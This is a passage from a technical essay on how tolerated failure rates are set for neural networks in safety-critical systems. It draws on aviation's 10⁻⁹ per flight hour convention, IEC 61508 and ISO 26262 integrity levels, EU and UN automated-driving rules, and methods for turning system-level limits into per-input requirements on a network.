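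They suggest setting a separate requirement for each category, so that a user could be stricter about stop signs than about parking signs. This answers much of the objection, but the same mistake can still be harmless on an empty road and fatal at a busy junction.

Their measure also leaves out wrong answers with low confidence scores, because a safety-critical system should warn its operator in such cases. That is reasonable if the warning works and the operator has time to respond. It also requires the scores to be reliable, which is not guaranteed.

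### Known faults are different from random wear

The comparison with engines is weakest for known counterexamples. Wear makes the time of an engine failure uncertain, but a network gives the same wrong answer every time it receives a given counterexample, so the only uncertainty is whether that input will occur. Ordinary software fails in the same way, and the safety-critical software industry has traditionally been reluctant to leave known faults in place.

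Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a computer system that had to shut down a nuclear reactor safely whenever conditions required it. The design target was a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ per demand, where a demand is an occasion that requires a shutdown. The target was fairly modest because the plant had other protection, including a simpler backup that used no software. A test of 4,603 realistic simulated demands without a failure would support the target at 99% confidence.

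One failure in 6,636 demands would support the same bound at the same confidence. But the regulator would not have accepted a system with a known fault, even if it met the target. Any failure meant finding and removing the fault, then testing again.

Littlewood and Wright point out that fixing a fault can introduce a worse one, and that the original fault may have contributed very little to the failure rate. They also show that repeating the original test after a repair can be too lenient, because an early failure is evidence of poor quality. In one version of their calculation, the first test needs 4,602 demands, and a failure on demand 1,000 raises the next test to 5,635. A failure on the last demand would lower it to 2,033. They therefore prefer to state the target as a probability of surviving a given number of future demands. With that target, every failure makes the next test longer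 than the original one.

The significance of a counterexample therefore depends on how it was found. A violation found in a small random sample of realistic inputs suggests that p may be too high. One found only through a directed search is weak evidence about p, since such a search can succeed even when p is tiny.

Aviation treats software differently from parts that wear out. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, does not set a failure probability for a program. It assigns each program a level from A to E according to the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how strictly developers must write and trace requirements, review the code and test it. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives. A low violation probability does not satisfy any of them by itself, so the jet engine precedent does not directly apply to a neural network.

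The practice of removing known faults has exceptions. *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, covers recorded problems that are still unresolved when a company seeks approval for a product. The US Federal Aviation Administration issued its own guidance, *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022). These documents are a closer precedent than engine wear for accepting a known counterexample, because they deal with specific, recorded problems.

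Removing every counterexample from a network is also harder than removing a fault from a program. A programmer may be able to change a few lines, but retraining can change every weight, and the old certificates then no longer apply. In the small network, raising the constant from 0.1 to 0.21 removes all the counterexamples but shifts the output by 0.11 for every input. A check outside the network is less intrusive. If the system switches to a safe fallback whenever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.85, it never uses the network's output in the corner that contains the counterexamples, and the network stays the same.

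### Conditions for tolerance

Accepting known counterexamples is defensible when all of these conditions hold:

- Nobody who might want a failure can choose or alter the inputs, or other safeguards prevent them from exploiting it.
- There is good evidence that violations are rare under realistic inputs, with a separate bound for each kind that could cause serious harm.
- The expected number of violations is acceptable for the whole fleet over its period of use, even if many of them happen together.
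- A backup that does not share the network's counterexamples, such as a different sensor or a simple rule, limits the harm.
- Engineers record and investigate each known counterexample. If it could plausibly occur in use, they repair the network or keep the input away from it, and they gather new evidence after any change.

A network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component could meet these conditions if its sensors are hard to tamper with and regular inspections would catch a bad estimate. The conditions are harder to meet for a network that reads road signs, because anyone can put a sticker on a sign. A car that relied on this network alone would fail the first condition, however small the violation probability. Accepting counterexamples would be easier to justify if the car also checked a trusted map of stop signs, at least for the signs on the map.

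## How are tolerated failure rates chosen?

Whether the expected number of violations in a fleet is acceptable depends on how much harm people decide to tolerate, which no proof or test can determine. They must express that limit as a rate, such as failures per flight hour or deaths per hour of driving. Aviation settled on its limits decades ago, mainly with broken parts in mind. Neural networks still have no agreed limits, and recent rules for automated vehicles leave much of the decision to the manufacturer.

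### Four principles for setting a rate

Regulators and engineers use four main principles, often together. One is to start from past accident rates. If buses have killed one person per ten million hours of service, a designer can adopt this rate, or some fraction of it, for a new bus system. The method needs only good records, but people may have put up with the recorded harm only because they knew no way to prevent it. Old records also make the limit too lenient if safety has improved since.

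A related principle requires a new system to be no worse than the one it replaces. French railway engineers call this GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". The word "overall" permits trade-offs. If a bus service kills eight passengers and two cyclists over some period, a driverless replacement that kills four of each would pass, even though it doubles the danger to cyclists. The principle cannot be applied when there is no existing system to compare against.

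British law instead requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Under 2001 guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is normally intolerable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The ALARP test matters mainly for risks between these limits.

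Suppose a safeguard costs £1 million and would prevent 0.1 expected deaths. That is £10 million per death prevented, or five times the benefit if planners value preventing a death at £2 million. Whether five times is grossly disproportionate is a matter of judgement, so ALARP does not produce a single rate. It still requires more than a fixed limit would, because a company that could cheaply halve a network's violation probability would have to do so even if the network already met its numerical target.

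Aviation relies mainly on a fourth principle, that the worse an effect is, the rarer it must be. This means stricter limits for worse effects, but somebody still has to choose the numbers. The British authorities used the accident record to do this.

### How aviation arrived at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The best-known figure in the field is the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure in a large aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular with the number AC 25.1309-1B, traces it to the certification of Concorde. The reasoning of the British Civil Aviation Authority had three steps:

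1. A severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.
2. Roughly 10% of these accidents resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems. Accidents of this kind should therefore be rarer than 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.
3. An aircraft has at most 100 different failure conditions that would be catastrophic. An equal share for each gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

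In one line, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The Concorde standard of the 1960s required only that the total for all hazards combined stay below 10⁻⁷. This was laborious to check, so the authority later added the assumption of 100 conditions, which lets engineers examine each condition separately. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

The limit applies to an average, which engineers calculate by predicting how often a failure condition will occur during the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type, then dividing by the total flight hours. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, the total is 60 million hours, and a condition exactly at the limit has an expected 0.06 occurrences. This fits the FAA's qualitative requirement that the condition should not be expected to occur in the life of the whole fleet. But if there were 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the expected number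 of catastrophes would be six.

None of the three inputs is precise. The 10% was a rough estimate and the 100 was an assumption. Assuming 1,000 conditions instead would lower the limit for each to 10⁻¹⁰. Fatal airliner accidents are also much rarer today than one in a million flight hours, and starting from 10⁻⁷ with the other inputs unchanged would also give 10⁻¹⁰. The FAA has kept the old values because the safety achieved in service with them and its other design rules remains acceptable, but it says they do not represent its goals or expectations for accident rates. The 10⁻⁹ figure is therefore best understood as a convention with a good record. Because that record reflects the whole set of rules, it is weak evidence for using the number alone in another industry.

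### The severity ladder and its limits

The full ladder has five classes. The rates are orders of magnitude, per flight hour, for each failure condition.

| Class | Typical effects | Allowed probability in words | Highest allowed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | None |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ |
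| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

The limit falls by a factor of 100 with each step in severity from minor to catastrophic. A calculated value can still be acceptable if it is up to twice the limit for a major condition, or up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one. The FAA does not require a calculation for minor conditions.

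Other requirements apply alongside the numerical limits. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and engineers must assume that any part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is. Several failures count as one unless engineers can show that they are independent. For hidden failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, one accepted method is to multiply the failure rate by the time the failure could go unnoticed and keep the result below 1/1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours. Even a calculated rate below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

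For neural networks, the most important restriction is that the probability values apply only to hazards that engineers can control statistically. The FAA's definitions distinguish failures, in which a part no longer works as intended, from errors, which include mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. Engineers address development errors through development assurance, a set of planned checks that become stricter as the possible effects become worse. DO-178C covers development assurance for software.

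A counterexample resembles a design error more than a broken part, since every component may be working as built. The ladder still applies to the network, because a failure condition can result from errors as well as failures. A network whose wrong output could bring down an aircraft is therefore part of a catastrophic condition. But the established method does not include the probability of the network's errors. An applicant who wanted to include a network's violation probability (p) in the calculation would have to propose a new method, which the FAA allows. The applicant would also have to address deliberate attacks separately, because the external events in the analysis do not include sabotage.

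### Industrial plants and cars

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, similarly groups safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The range of tolerated failure rates for each level depends on whether the function acts at most once a year or more often.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand, for functions that act rarely | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
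|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has nearly 10,000 hours. If a function faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in ten, it fails dangerously about once in 100,000 hours. The nuclear shutdown system that Littlewood and Wright describe has a target of at most 10⁻³ failures per demand, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

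Engineers can derive the tolerated failure rate from a tolerated accident rate. Suppose a plant's owner accepts one explosion in 20,000 years, and conditions that could cause one arise every ten years. The safety function will face 2,000 demands in 20,000 years and may fail on only one of them. The tolerated rate is therefore 5 × 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, which is in the band for safety integrity level (SIL) 3. This calculation takes the acceptable accident rate as an input, so the owner has to choose that rate some other way.

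To show that a design meets its band, engineers calculate the rate of random hardware failures, such as a stuck relay or a burnt-out chip. The standard classifies faults in specifications and software as systematic, because they produce the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. For these faults, it lists development techniques that become more demanding from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A network's counterexamples are also systematic, so a SIL 3 label on the computer that runs the network does not bound their probability.

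ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could do so, and how well a driver could control it. The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. The target rate for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour at level D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour at level C. The level C target is only a recommendation at level B, and level A has no target. Level D also requires at least 99% of the relevant hardware faults to be harmless by themselves or covered by a safety mechanism.

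Like those in IEC 61508, these targets exclude software faults. ISO 26262 as a whole also excludes hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a camera system works as designed but misses a pedestrian against a low sun. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards. Under it, developers define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, but it does not give a universal rate.

The vehicle network in the fleet example above has one expected violation every 28 hours, or 0.036 per hour. If it ran on a computer that meets the level D target of 10⁻⁸ per hour, it would give wrong answers millions of times more often than the hardware failed dangerously, without breaking any hardware target.

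### Who sets the number for automated driving?

European law does cover these shortcomings. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles and includes hazards from missed or false detections in its definition of operational safety. The vehicle must be free of unreasonable risk, meaning the overall risk to occupants and other road users must be no higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service.

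Under paragraph 7.1.1 of the regulation's Annex II, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria and must take into account accident data where they exist, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. A footnote gives an indicative, non-binding figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. Manufacturers may use other metrics and methods if they can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk.

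At an average speed of 40 km/h, this rate is one death per 400 million kilometres, which is, by a rough estimate, somewhat stricter than the present EU average. About 20,000 people die on EU roads each year, and if the EU's roughly 250 million cars are each driven for 300 hours a year, the average is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving. The right comparison depends on the service, since a slow shuttle and a motorway truck carry different risks.

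The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ applies to each failure condition, while the European figure is a total for all causes, so the European figure does not mean that cars may be 100 times more dangerous than aircraft. Its closest aviation counterpart is the 10⁻⁷ in the second step of the Concorde calculation, but that counts severe accidents, each of which could kill hundreds of people, and the European figure counts individual deaths.

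A failure rate that looks small for one vehicle can permit many deaths as a fleet grows. The EU has so far limited most approvals to 1,500 new vehicles of a type per year. If each vehicle drives 3,000 hours a year, a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour means 0.45 deaths a year for 1,500 vehicles and 300 for a million. The larger fleet might still save lives overall if human drivers would have killed more people in the same traffic.

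The footnote remains in force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change Annex II. It mainly covers automated valet parking, for which it lifts the limit on vehicle numbers and adds an annex with a different division of roles. For these systems, the approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria for the tests. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path. The collision requirement appears to be a non-probabilistic property, but the authority checks it in selected test scenarios, so a pass does not prove that no counterexample exists.

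ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, had objected to the manufacturers' role when the 2022 regulation was still a draft. It argued that regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers should demonstrate that they meet it. It also wanted the level to be:

- stricter than recent accident data for the same service or area;
- based on serious injuries as well as deaths;
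- subject to regular review, so that it becomes stricter over time.

The adopted text still lets manufacturers define the criteria, and its example counts only deaths. Their freedom has limits, because the definition of unreasonable risk sets a ceiling and, as ETSC acknowledged, approval authorities review the criteria. But the choice of comparison data can matter as much as the number. ETSC gave the example of a valet parking system measured against decades-old national accident data. Such a system could meet its criterion and still make car parks more dangerous than they are now.

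### A safety case in place of a threshold

The United Nations rules on automated driving rely even less on a single number. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel texts, one for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as the EU members and Japan, and one for countries such as the United States, Canada and China. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human.

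Manufacturers show this with a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim about the vehicle's safety. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the evidence must come from simulation, closed tracks and real roads, and that manufacturers also need an audited system for managing safety. After a vehicle goes on sale, they must promptly report critical events, such as collisions, and submit safety data every year. The rules also assume that the software does not learn while driving. If it did, the change in its weights would invalidate any certificate.

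The drafting group deliberately left out a number. In March 2026 its Japanese co-chair told the forum that the drafts relied less on strict pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service, according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the draft contained no quantitative performance requirements and let countries adapt it to their own legal systems.

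"A competent and careful human driver" is a stricter standard than "the average driver", because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If such drivers account for half of all deaths but only a small share of the driving, a system that matches the average would be nearly twice as dangerous as a careful driver. The Scottish Law Commission considered both standards for British law, and a third based on a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. Some respondents thought all three were too low. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the careful and competent driver standard.

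It is difficult to derive a failure rate from this driver because accident statistics seldom record whether everyone involved was competent and careful, and a model of an ideal driver depends on assumptions about, for example, reaction time. Proposed UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the driver as a general point of comparison. Manufacturers explain how they apply the concept, and the guidance sets no preferred approach, so two companies could reach different tolerated rates for the same road and both comply.

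A safety case has an advantage over a single threshold when a network has known counterexamples. It can describe each counterexample, the evidence that it is rare and the safeguard that limits the harm, whereas a rate combines all the counterexamples into one number. A probabilistic certificate can serve as evidence in a safety case, but the manufacturer must also justify the tolerated rate and the input distribution. How well this works depends largely on whether the authority has the expertise to challenge that justification.

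### Machine learning in aircraft

The rules for machine learning in aviation are not yet finished. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07. According to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025), this proposal sets out a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to the different parts of aviation. Both are steps in a consultation, so NPA 2025-07 does not by itself impose duties on manufacturers. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still presented NPA 2025-07 as a main element of its approach, together with a draft third issue of its concept paper on artificial intelligence.

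EASA's guidance centres on learning assurance, meaning documented control over the data, training and testing of a network. Learning assurance is similar to development assurance for ordinary software. The second issue of the concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA says the draft third issue extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

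EASA does not appear to have set a separate failure rate for neural networks. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, its terms of reference for the new rules, links those rules to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which call for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but give no figure. The tolerated failure rates still come from the rules for aircraft systems as a whole, where EASA uses the same severity classes and probabilities as the FAA.

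The industry's own standard is also late. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write technical standards for aviation, has worked on it since 2019 under the designations ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes it as a process standard, so it will probably mainly affect how companies develop and check networks. A company that wants to certify a network for an aircraft today therefore has numerical limits for the surrounding system and draft guidance on developing the network, but no official figure for how often the network's output may be wrong.

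### Should a public authority fix the rate in advance?

Levy and Perl proposed in 2026 that a public authority fix the tolerated failure rate before anyone tests the system. One reason to do so is that a limit set after testing can be chosen to make the system pass. The small network introduced at the beginning has a violation probability of 0.125% per input. A developer who knew this could set the tolerated rate at 0.2% and declare that the network had passed, although it would fail under a public limit of 0.1%.

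Who sets the limit also affects its legitimacy. The people at risk from an automated vehicle include pedestrians who never agreed to that risk, and a public body can hear their views and answer for its decision. A manufacturer gains from a lenient limit and bears only part of the harm. Aviation is a partial precedent, since its limits have been public for decades and apply to every manufacturer. The proposal would go further by extending such limits from broken parts to a network's own mistakes.

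However, a rate would constrain developers little unless the authority also specified the unit, the property, the severity of the violations that count, and above all the input distribution. If the developer of the small network is allowed to assume that neither input exceeds 0.96, p falls to about 0.005%, and the network easily meets the 0.1% limit. A developer who controls the distribution can therefore undo much of the effect of a public rate. But to fix the distribution itself, the authority would need detailed knowledge of how and where each product will operate. It often lacks this knowledge, though the manufacturer usually has it.

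The number could also be too strict and keep out a system that would cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. If it is too lenient, it may give legal cover to avoidable harm, and a company that meets it has little reason to improve further. One number for a whole class of products would not account for differences in use, such as between a delivery robot on a pavement and a truck on a motorway. If the required rate is very low, it may be impossible to show by testing that a product meets it.

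These objections are stronger against a single universal rate than against public limits in general. An authority could set a ceiling for each level of severity and each type of service, publish the accident data behind it, and review it every few years, as ETSC recommends. Before testing begins, the manufacturer could propose an input distribution, outside experts could examine it, and the authority could approve it. A duty to reduce risk further where reasonably practicable would preserve the incentive to improve. It would also require a manufacturer to repair a known counterexample when the repair is cheap, even if the network's failure rate is already below the ceiling.

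## How does a failure rate for a whole system become a requirement on one network?

A public limit on failures would apply to a whole vehicle or aircraft and would usually be set per hour, whereas a network's violation probability (p) applies to one component and is measured per input. To derive a limit on p, engineers divide the system's limit among hazards and components and convert hours into inputs. Both steps depend on how often failures happen together, and a wrong assumption about this can change the resulting limit by a factor of thousands.

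### From hours to encounters

As in IEC 61508, functions that run continuously usually have limits per hour, and functions that act rarely have limits per demand. A car's pedestrian detector is a mixture. It runs all the time, but a miss matters only when someone is in the way. A useful unit is therefore the encounter, a situation in which the car will hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. Each encounter is a demand on the braking function, and

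failures per hour = encounters per hour × probability of failure per encounter.

The following example uses invented figures and treats every failure to brake as fatal.

1. The vehicle may cause at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.
2. The designers allot a tenth of this to missed pedestrians, which leaves 10⁻⁸ per hour.
3. The car has 0.1 encounters per hour, so the braking function may fail in 10⁻⁸ ÷ 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ of encounters.
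4. A backup, such as a radar that can brake by itself, fails in one encounter in 1,000. If it fails independently of the network, the network may fail in 10⁻⁷ × 1,000 = 10⁻⁴ of encounters.

The limit depends on where the car drives. In a city centre with one encounter per hour, the limit for the same network would be 10⁻⁵.

For a real system, engineers draw such calculations as a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the component failures that could cause it. The probabilities of several failures roughly add if any one of them is enough, and multiply if all of them must happen together and they are independent. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds a fault tree for an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables. In one branch, the robot misclassifies an object, navigates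 erratically, and fails to keep a safe distance from the equipment. Engineers can work up such a tree to find the probability of the accident, or down it to find how reliable each component must be.

### When the backup fails at the same moment

Step 4 requires the backup's failure rate in the encounters where the network also fails. The backup's overall failure rate can be used instead only if the failures are independent. If the backup fails in half of the encounters where the network fails, the network may fail in only 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters. This limit is 500 times stricter than before, although the backup still fails in only one encounter in 1,000 overall.

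Two differently built components can fail together because the same conditions are hard for both. Suppose that 1% of encounters happen in dense fog, where the network fails 0.9% of the time and the backup 9%. In clear weather, the rates are 0.001% and 0.01%. Overall, the network fails in about one encounter in 10,000 and the backup in about one in 1,000, as in the example. Even if the two fail independently within each kind of weather, both fail in about 8 encounters per million, which is about 80 times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall rates.

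Under the European Commission's voluntary guidance, a manufacturer may split a risk criterion into parts and test each part on real roads (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval*). This is allowed if harm occurs only when several shortcomings coincide and the system's design makes them independent to "a certain degree". For example, a function that may fail in 10⁻⁷ of encounters could consist of two independent parts that each fail in about one encounter in 3,000, which is far easier to test. But the guidance does not specify what degree of independence is enough, and this can matter a lot, as the fog example shows.

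Road data alone will rarely show how well the backup handles the network's failures. A network that fails in 10⁻⁴ of encounters, with 0.1 encounters per hour, fails about once in 100,000 hours of driving, so engineers would wait a long time to observe enough failures. They could instead search for situations that make the network fail, recreate them on a track or in simulation, and count how often the backup copes. This gives direct evidence about joint failures, but only for the kinds of situation that the search finds.

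Aviation regulators give a network less credit for the system around it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA does not let an applicant develop a network to a lower assurance level just because it is part of a larger system. The FAA took the same position on a small Collins Aerospace network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, even though the function was in level D, the lowest level with a safety effect. A backup may therefore allow a network a higher failure rate, while the rules for developing the network stay the same.

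### From encounters to camera frames

The limit per encounter must still be converted into a limit per input, because the network receives many images of the same pedestrian. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second, and the car brakes too late only if the network misses the pedestrian in all ten frames of one critical second. The tolerated rate of misses per frame depends on how the misses are correlated across frames.

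| Relation between misses | Condition for failing in 10⁻⁴ of encounters | Tolerated misses per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | p¹⁰ = 10⁻⁴ | 40% |
| After a miss, the next frame is also a miss 90% of the time | p × 0.9⁹ = 10⁻⁴ | 0.026% |
| All ten frames are misses, or none is | p = 10⁻⁴ | 0.01% |

Misses tend to persist from one frame to the next, as in the fleet example, so the true limit is likely to be much closer to the bottom of the table than to the first row. The limit in the first row would allow a detector to miss a pedestrian in two frames out of five.

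The same mistake can inflate the evidence from a test. If engineers record 1,000 encounters of 100 frames each, they have 100,000 images, but possibly little more evidence than from 1,000 independent trials. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims in the worst case. The problem is older than neural networks, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) cites earlier models of software that runs in a loop and receives similar inputs on successive runs.

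In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) try to explicitly connect a detector's performance on individual frames to a vehicle's crash rate. They point to an earlier safety case template that includes the claims that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector finds traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them. The template does not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

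Their own method starts from a dangerous situation, such as waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. Engineers work out which sequences of perception errors would make the car turn too early. One such sequence might be missing a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames. The engineers then split the crash limit into three rates: how often the situation arises, how often a dangerous sequence occurs in it, and how often a crash follows. They derive limits for errors in single frames only at the last stage, with separate limits for different viewing conditions. This makes the requirement much more relevant to safety than average accuracy, because a missed car 200 metres away may be harmless. However, someone must identify every dangerous sequence, because the limit does not cover any that are overlooked.

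Software between the network and the brakes also matters. A tracker, for example, follows an object from frame to frame and can bridge short gaps in detection. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the link between network and tracker as part of the safety assessment of a camera system that detects other aircraft.

### Risk budgets weighted by exposure

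A network does not fail equally often in all conditions, so a single limit per encounter can be divided further. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a risk budget in which each condition counts in proportion to how often it occurs:

P_total ≈ ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + … + ω_kP_k ≤ p_max.

Here Pᵢ is the probability of failure in condition i, and ωᵢ is the exposure weight, an estimate of how often the condition arises. For the braking network above, a budget might look like this, again with invented figures.

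| Condition | Share of encounters | Tolerated failures per encounter | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Darkness | 9% | 1 in 2,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Low sun facing the camera | 1% | 1 in 250 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All | 100% | | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is just under the limit of 10⁻⁴. Developers can use the budget to see where improvement would help most, but it also allows a pedestrian crossing in front of a low sun to face 400 times the daylight risk. A separate limit for each condition would prevent most of the risk from being concentrated in the rarest ones.

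Levy and Perl illustrate the formula with an emergency braking system whose camera suffers from glare, a scratched lens and thermal noise. The example is a sketch without measured results. It compares an aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour directly with the probability that a random disturbance of an image causes a misclassification, without resolving the difference in units. At ten images a second, a probability of 10⁻⁹ per image means 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ errors per hour, which is 36,000 times the hourly limit if every error counts as a failure. If there were only one demand every ten hours, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per demand would be ten times stricter than necessary. The formula works if each weight is the number of encounters per hour in the corresponding condition and each Pᵢ is a probability per encounter.

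The procedure also starts from images that the network classifies correctly. Like the noise figures in PRBench, the estimate therefore leaves out mistakes the network makes without any added disturbance, and a safety case would need to count those mistakes separately.

The three conditions also overlap, because thermal noise is always present and glare can fall on a scratched lens. Engineers who test each disturbance alone will miss failures that only a combination causes, but they will count some failures twice if they include combinations under several headings. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that simply adding residual risks "is not suitable", because the remaining failures generally arise in rare and unusual conditions. One of the approaches they accept weights simulated scenarios by frequency, so the warning does not rule out every sum. A weighted sum is sound when the conditions do not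 overlap, together cover all the driving in question, and have weights based on data.

### Building a failure rate from single inputs

Risk budgets work downwards from the system. Robustness results start at the other end, with the inputs around one image. To combine them into a rate for the whole network, engineers need an operational profile, an estimate of how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, introduced a method for this, which Dong and colleagues extended. It has four steps:

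1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate from operational data the probability wᵢ that an input falls in cell i.
3. Sample inputs in each cell to estimate pᵢ, the share that the network labels wrongly.
4. Add the results: p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_mp_m.

The method also accounts for the uncertainty in each estimate when computing an upper bound on p. Dong and colleagues tried it on three artificial problems with two inputs each. The first, set by Siemens Mobility, needed 62,500 cells.

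| Problem | Error on test data | Average over cells, equal weights | Average weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens problem, errors cluster near the boundary between the labels, where inputs are also most common, so using the profile raises the estimate by almost two thirds. The gap between the first and last columns is more worrying, because the error rate on the test data is up to ten times higher than the method's result. If the test data follow the profile, as the method assumes its data do, both figures are estimates of p.

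One likely cause is how the method treats cells that contain no data. It takes the network's most common answer in such a cell as the correct label, so a cell where the network is consistently wrong counts as almost free of errors. This would fit the table, where the gap is widest for sparse data and narrowest for dense data. The published upper bounds, such as 0.490% for the Siemens problem, allow for sampling error but not for these wrong labels.

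Images need a further shortcut, because cutting each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into just five intervals would produce more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ cells. Dong and colleagues instead train a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the profile in this smaller space, and test randomly selected regions around known images. The final bound accounts for the uncertainty from this selection but not for errors in the profile or the local estimates, which they assume to be negligible.

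They applied this version to the underwater robot in simulation and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Training against attacks reduced the estimated misclassification probability of the underwater robot's network. For the wheeled robot, the same kind of training lowered average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 0.98 to about 0.81. The results suggested that a loss this large can cancel the benefit of greater robustness, which a local robustness score alone would not have shown.

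Neither study gets all the way from a failure rate for the system to a requirement on the network. For the underwater robot, Dong and colleagues suggest human divers as the benchmark but lack data on how often divers fail, so their fault tree has no numerical target at the top. They also assess only classification, leaving location errors, late detections and tracking for future work. In 2025, Zhao, who took part in this research, still listed complete case studies among the field's open problems.

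The weakest step is inferring a failure of the whole system from a wrong label on an image. The profile method gives a probability per random image and assumes that successive images are independent, whereas the braking requirement concerns whole encounters and depends on what the backup does in them. Engineers could avoid both independence assumptions by testing the complete braking function on whole encounters drawn from the operational profile. But they would then have to show that the complete function fails with probability at most 10⁻⁷ per encounter, instead of showing 10⁻⁴ for the network.

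## How can the probability of a violation be bounded by proof?

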